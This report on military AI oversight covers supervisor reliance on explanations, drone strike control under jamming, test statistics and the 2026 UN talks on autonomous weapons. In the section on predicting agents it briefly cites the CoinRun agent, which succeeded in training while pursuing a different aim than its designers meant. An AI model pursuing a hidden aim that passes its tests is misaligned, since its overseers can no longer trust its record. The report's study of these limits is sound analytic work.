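### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

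Designers often try to help supervisors by showing how a system reached its answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications.

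People were more likely to accept the verdict, whether it was right or wrong, when they saw the separate assessments. The effect came from cases where the two assessments agreed.

| When the two assessments agreed | Overall verdict only | Assessments also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |

The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Showing people that the assessments disagreed made almost no difference to their decisions. A targeting display could mislead in the same way if two of its panels agreed only because both used the same old record.

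Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help people reject wrong advice. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed people a model's two most likely answers, with reasons, on questions where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

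*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, explanations did not affect people's confidence, but their confidence rose when the AI's stated certainty was high.

Some explanations do help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which cited sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. These features give people something to check. A recent, dated image of a target would probably help a supervisor more than a fluent argument that the building is a barracks.

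People can learn to discount an overconfident system if they see its mistakes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right. When the AI was overconfident, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten of 50 trials and 19% in the last ten. But they found out immediately after each trial whether the AI had been right, and the relationship between its confidence and accuracy never changed. An officer may wait weeks to learn what a strike hit, and a move to new terrain can make earlier lessons about the system wrong.

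### Operator control in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone companies say they leave the final strike decision to a person. Air Force Times quotes Aero Center's director, Ihor Matviyuk, as saying that the strike "is always carried out by the operator's command", to protect civilians. The operator may have information that the software lacks, such as a radio report that a friendly crew has captured the vehicle on the screen. But Matviyuk also wants drones to depend less and less on their operators, so the practice may change.

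The jammers that CSIS describes can cut the operator's link to the drone in the last 200–300 metres of flight, after the operator has approved a target. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers that distance in 10 to 15 seconds. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target in that time, or the tracker drifts to another vehicle, the operator cannot see this or call off the attack.

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when it loses its link to the operator. If it continues towards the approved target, nobody can correct a mistake. If it breaks off, the enemy can stop every attack with a jammer. If it looks for a new target, recognition software makes the choice and nobody can check it. A fibre-optic cable avoids the problem by letting the operator watch and intervene until impact.

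For drones that rely on radio, designers could limit how long an approval lasts without a link. A 15-second limit would let a drone flying at 20 metres per second cross the last 300 metres under jamming. If it lost contact 2 kilometres away, it would break off after 15 seconds instead of flying for 100 seconds towards a scene nobody could see.

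## How can anyone show that a system is predictable enough to use?

Supervisors cannot catch every error in time, so an army needs evidence about a system before sending it into combat. Tests can show that a system rarely fails in conditions like those tested, but not how it will behave in conditions that nobody thought to specify. No forecasting method can fully predict that behaviour either. Someone therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough, and governments disagree about whether a treaty should set the standard.

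### What a run of successful tests proves

If engineers test a drone's recognition software 300 times without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, because software with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 tests only about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). In general, n trials without a failure show, at the same confidence level, that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million.

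If one trial fails, the engineers need about 473 trials instead of 300 to support the same claim. Requiring zero failures also rejects good systems. Software with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted figure, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A test of 2,000 trials that allowed up to 12 failures would give at least the same confidence, and this software would pass it about 79% of the time. But each extra field trial requires a flight and a crew, and sometimes destroys the drone.

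The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use. Three hundred pictures of one tank on one afternoon provide little more evidence than a single trial. The result also applies to only one version of the software, so an army that retrains its model every week must repeat the test each time or rely on evidence about a version it no longer uses.

The number of conditions to test grows very quickly as more factors are considered. Suppose ten factors might affect the software and each has two settings, such as day or night, dry or snowy ground, and bare or netted vehicles. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Testing each one 300 times would take 307,200 trials, or about 84 years at ten test flights a day.

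Engineers can avoid most of this work if failures never depend on more than two conditions at once. Six well-chosen combinations cover every pair of settings for any two conditions, and testing them takes 1,800 trials. However, any three conditions have eight combinations of settings, so six tests always miss some of them. A camera system that detects tanks under netting in snow, under netting at night, and in snow at night may still miss a netted tank on a snowy night. The six tests also don't cover any condition beyond the ten listed.

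Simulators can run huge numbers of trials cheaply. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated flights or other test cases, while a purely physical system might need only a few test conditions. But the results are evidence only about the conditions the simulator can represent.

### Errors outside the tested conditions

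Suppose a system makes errors 2% of the time in the conditions it was tested in, which make up 80% of its use, and 60% of the time in other conditions. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 60% = 13.6%, nearly seven times the rate in testing. An error rate of 60% is plausible, since Shaya's radar classifier was wrong on 77% of images from new scenes.

An army will seldom know the error rate in untested conditions, but it can calculate an upper limit by assuming that the system is always wrong there, as in the last column of this table.

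| Share of use outside tested conditions | Overall error if 60% are wrong there | Overall error if all are wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 13.6% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 31% | 51% |

To guarantee an overall error rate below 5%, this army would have to limit use outside the tested conditions to about 3% of all uses. More trials in conditions it has already tested would hardly change that limit. It would gain more by testing new conditions or by keeping the system inside its operating envelope. It can easily enforce an envelope based on altitude or season, but it may not notice when a new enemy vehicle arrives.

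The Pentagon usually judges whether a technology is ready by its Technology Readiness Level, which runs from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when a system has worked successfully in operation. The scale does not measure predictability. Browne and Bailey, of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, point out that a model could reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution.

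Browne and Bailey propose five further criteria. A system should keep to its commanders' goals and rules, have enough test evidence behind it, and remain under proper oversight after deployment. Its training and test data should suit the mission, and its users should understand its limits. They accept that complete confidence is impossible because some dangers will always be unknown, so they ask for documented tests and a clear account of how the system fails. Such tests cost money and slow deployment, but they consider them worthwhile given the harm a failure in combat could do.

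### Can engineers forecast performance elsewhere?

Engineers could run fewer tests if a model's score in familiar conditions predicted its score in new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found that it often does. They compared many models on ordinary test data and on data from changed conditions, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Models that scored higher on one usually scored higher on the other, and the paired scores lay close to a straight line when plotted on rescaled axes.

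Suppose three older detectors scored 80%, 85% and 90% on an army's usual test, and 50%, 55% and 60% in a new region. A new detector that scores 94% on the usual test would probably score about 64% in that region. The army could make this forecast without testing the new detector there.

But to draw the line, the army needs labelled images from the new region, and a line for one region may not hold in another. Before a war, the army therefore cannot make this forecast for places where it has no data. Miller's team also found that the pattern was much weaker for some artificially corrupted photographs and for images of tissue from new hospitals. The pattern also could not have predicted which of D'Amour's 50 networks would do best on pixelated photographs, because their scores on ordinary photographs were almost identical.

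Even where the pattern holds overall, better models can do worse on some groups of images. Suppose a test in a new region has 700 images of vehicles on roads and 300 of vehicles in woodland. An old model gets 70% of the road images and 60% of the woodland images right, or 67% overall. A new one gets 85% and 40%, or 71.5% overall. An army fighting in the woods would be better off with the old model, despite its lower overall score.

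*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) reports such groups in widely used benchmarks. Some made up more than half of the test images from the new conditions. Engineers should therefore check the trend separately for each kind of terrain and target. This requires more labelled data, and engineers may not know which groups to look for.

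### What past behaviour reveals about an agent

Commanders also want to know what a system that chooses actions will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much an observer can work out from an agent's behaviour in training about its choices in new conditions.

The three Google DeepMind researchers made two generous assumptions. The agent acts as if it were choosing whatever a model of the world predicts will work best, and that model correctly predicts the result of every decision in the training environment. These assumptions rule out ordinary incompetence. The observer can see every decision and its result, but not the model. Many different models fit the same observations but make different predictions about new conditions.

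Bellot and colleagues proved that if an agent receives information that something in its environment has changed, and the observer has no idea how it changed, the observer cannot rule out any decision in any situation, even with more observations from training. For any two decisions, some model that fits everything the observer has seen would make the agent prefer the first, and another would make it prefer the second.

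The observer can sometimes rule out a decision if the change is known. Suppose a drone can fly to its target along a valley or over a ridge, and is about to move to a region that is always foggy. In training, there was fog 90% of the time. In fog, the valley route succeeded 90% of the time and the ridge route 20%.

The observer does not know what the agent's model predicts for fog in the other 10% of cases, which may have differed in some hidden way, such as stronger wind. At worst for the valley route, it would fail in all of them. At best for the ridge route, it would succeed in all of them. The agent's model must therefore give

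- the valley route a success rate of at least 0.9 × 90% = 81%
- the ridge route a success rate of at most 0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28%.

The observer can conclude that the drone will not choose the ridge. If fog had been present only 40% of the time, the limits would be at least 36% for the valley and at most 68% for the ridge, so the drone might choose either. In this example, the observer can rule out a route only if fog was present at least 59% of the time in training. Testers can therefore say more about a future change if it was already common in training.

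The observer can also set tighter limits if the agent trained in several environments where engineers deliberately varied some of the things that will change. Knowing how common each input is in the new environment can help too, but it is not always enough. In one of the paper's examples, a medical agent moves to a population in which 90% of patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in training. Even with those figures, the observer cannot rule out either of two treatments.

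All these limits also depend on knowing how the agent's aim relates to the one its engineers measured, and they no longer hold if the two might be unrelated. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin shows that an agent can succeed throughout training while pursuing a different aim.

The theorem is about what observers can prove, so it does not imply that agents will behave erratically in practice. Engineers can learn more by examining an agent's network or by testing it in the new conditions. But a record of good behaviour cannot by itself guarantee anything about how an agent will behave after a change that nobody can describe. Similarly, the Ben-David bound is useful only with information about the new conditions.

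### American rules for testing autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version required realistic tests of these weapons, including tests against opponents who adapt. Senior officials had to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive set no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of test conditions.

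Rules written this way depend heavily on the people who apply them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 people to about 45. The office independently oversees the testing of major weapons and reports to both Congress and the Pentagon. Hegseth said some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut mainly weakens the independent check on whether those tests were realistic.

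The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 added to the pressure for speed by directing the department to become an "AI-first" force. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) examines the obstacles to this, drawing on interviews and Steckler's experience as an Army aviation officer.

### Should armies field systems sooner?

The strongest reason to hurry is that an army that waits for a major war to begin may have no time to prepare. Steckler argues that large numbers of autonomous drones would require new factories, alternatives to Chinese parts, and changes to doctrine and training. Using a system also reveals things that tests miss, as Ukraine's supply of combat footage has shown.

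Delay also does harm if the older method makes more mistakes. Suppose an army's current method makes errors 10% of the time. A new system has the error rates from the earlier example, 2% in tested conditions and 60% elsewhere. If 5% of its use falls outside the tested conditions, its overall error rate is 4.9%, so keeping the old method would cause about twice as many errors. If the share is 20%, the new system's error rate is 13.6%, and the old method is better. The two methods have the same error rate when the share is about 14%.

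The same test results can therefore justify using a system in one region and not in another. The comparison also has to include the kinds of errors each method makes. A system that misses fewer tanks but attacks more ambulances may be unacceptable even if it makes fewer errors overall.

Steckler wants the Pentagon to accept more risk in operations and drop failing projects quickly, but to modernise testing rather than eliminate it. Steckler warns that gutting the department's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting AI, because they will use it widely only if they trust it. A total war with an equally strong opponent would speed up reviews and bring in money, but some technical problems would still take time to solve.

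Testing and speed conflict less if an army introduces a system in stages. It can first run new recognition software alongside the existing method without acting on the results, while analysts label the cases where the two methods disagree. This produces evidence from the conditions in which the software will be used, although it won't reveal mistakes that both methods make. The army might then use the software to direct surveillance cameras, where a false alarm wastes time but doesn't kill anyone, before connecting it to a weapon. The earlier stages don't help much if the enemy changes how it operates before the last one.

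### Predictability as a legal test

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its policy requires similar reviews. The lawyers who conduct these reviews rely on engineers' tests. Tests that covered only temperate farmland provide little support for approving the weapon for use in a desert city.

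The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in armed conflicts, recommended a more specific rule in May 2021, a treaty ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*). The ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain because of how the weapons are designed or used. The ICRC gives the indiscriminate effects of such weapons as a main reason for the ban (ICRC, 2022).

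A soldier who fires an ordinary missile chooses its target, but an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general description, such as the shape and heat of a tank. In a position paper, ICRC (2026) concludes from this that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. Machine learning adds to this uncertainty, because under distribution shift the user may not know which objects the software will match to the description.

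ICRC (2019) also compares weapons with civilian machines such as autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars, for which industry standards already set strict requirements for predictability, reliability and human intervention. A weapon can do at least as much harm as these machines and, unlike an industrial robot, faces adversaries who try to deceive it.

One objection is that every weapon is somewhat unpredictable, so the standard depends on what "sufficiently" means. An artillery officer cannot say exactly where each shell will land, but knows how widely the shells will scatter. If the user only needs to know a weapon's error rate under stated conditions, many learned systems could pass when used within well-tested limits, but every autonomous weapon fails if the user must know each target in advance. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, but it would allow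 others under strict regulation. Its standard must therefore lie between these two, but the ICRC does not set a number.

Another objection is that the law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Russia argues more broadly that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons without new rules. The ICRC itself says that the ban in the UN draft reflects existing law. Its better argument for a treaty is that a general ban on indiscriminate attacks doesn't specify which tests a government must run or what evidence it must keep.

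A ban would also be hard to enforce. An inspector could not tell by looking at a drone how its software was trained or tested, and armies keep test results secret so that enemies cannot exploit the weaknesses found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that governments may resist limiting themselves for fear of losing an advantage to rivals. Almost any rule on military software would be hard to enforce, but a rule about predictability would be especially so because it depends on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

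### The United Nations draft

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using these weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires.

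This rule applies to a weapon in particular circumstances, which suits machine learning well. A drone that reliably recognises tanks in open country might be lawful there and unlawful in a town where nobody has tested it. Limiting a weapon's effects also requires different evidence from anticipating them. An army can limit a drone's effects by restricting where it operates, for how long, and how many attacks it may make, even if the army doesn't know its error rate. To anticipate the effects, the army also needs to know roughly how often the drone will attack the wrong thing in that place.

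Under the December draft, a weapon should not be able to significantly change the limits of its own mission, including through machine learning during use, without a person's involvement. States should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. The review requirement is hard to apply to frequent retraining, because engineers may not know whether a new version behaves very differently until they have tested it. One solution would be to run a standard set of tests after each update and repeat the legal review if the results change by more than an agreed amount.

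The December draft does not use the words "predictable" or "reliable". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports complaints that agreed wording on predictability had been dropped. The wording returned in the July 2026 draft, which requires that a weapon identify, select and attack targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The July draft also called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". One delegation wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to a United Nations transcript.

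There was also disagreement over how binding these requirements should be. The December draft says that states "should" carry out tests, in addition to meeting their legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group, the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for the phrase about existing obligations to be removed and for the whole text to become legally binding, which would make it illegal for a state to skip the tests.

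The ICRC considered the July draft a good enough basis for treaty negotiations, but asked for it to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. An earlier version had included the restriction on objects. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. This is concept shift, because the bus looks the same throughout while its status as a military target changes. The restriction would avoid many such cases without requiring better recognition software, but it would not cover a tank that has changed sides.

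None of these rules would cover every system that this kind of error affects. The draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. Software that recommends targets for officers to approve, as Maven did in the war on Iran, falls outside that definition. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice.

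### The November 2026 review conference

A revised draft appeared on 3 September 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, according to a UN record of what its chair later told a preparatory meeting. Magnus Løvold, a journalist who favours a treaty, calls the final report heavily watered down.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide on the proposal. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

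The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia held that existing law was enough and cited an earlier paper in which it had argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Both objected to new binding rules in general rather than to the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the last two days. A plan to negotiate a protocol became a plan for an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

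The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could probably agree on a stricter text that way, but it would bind the United States and Russia only if those countries chose to join.
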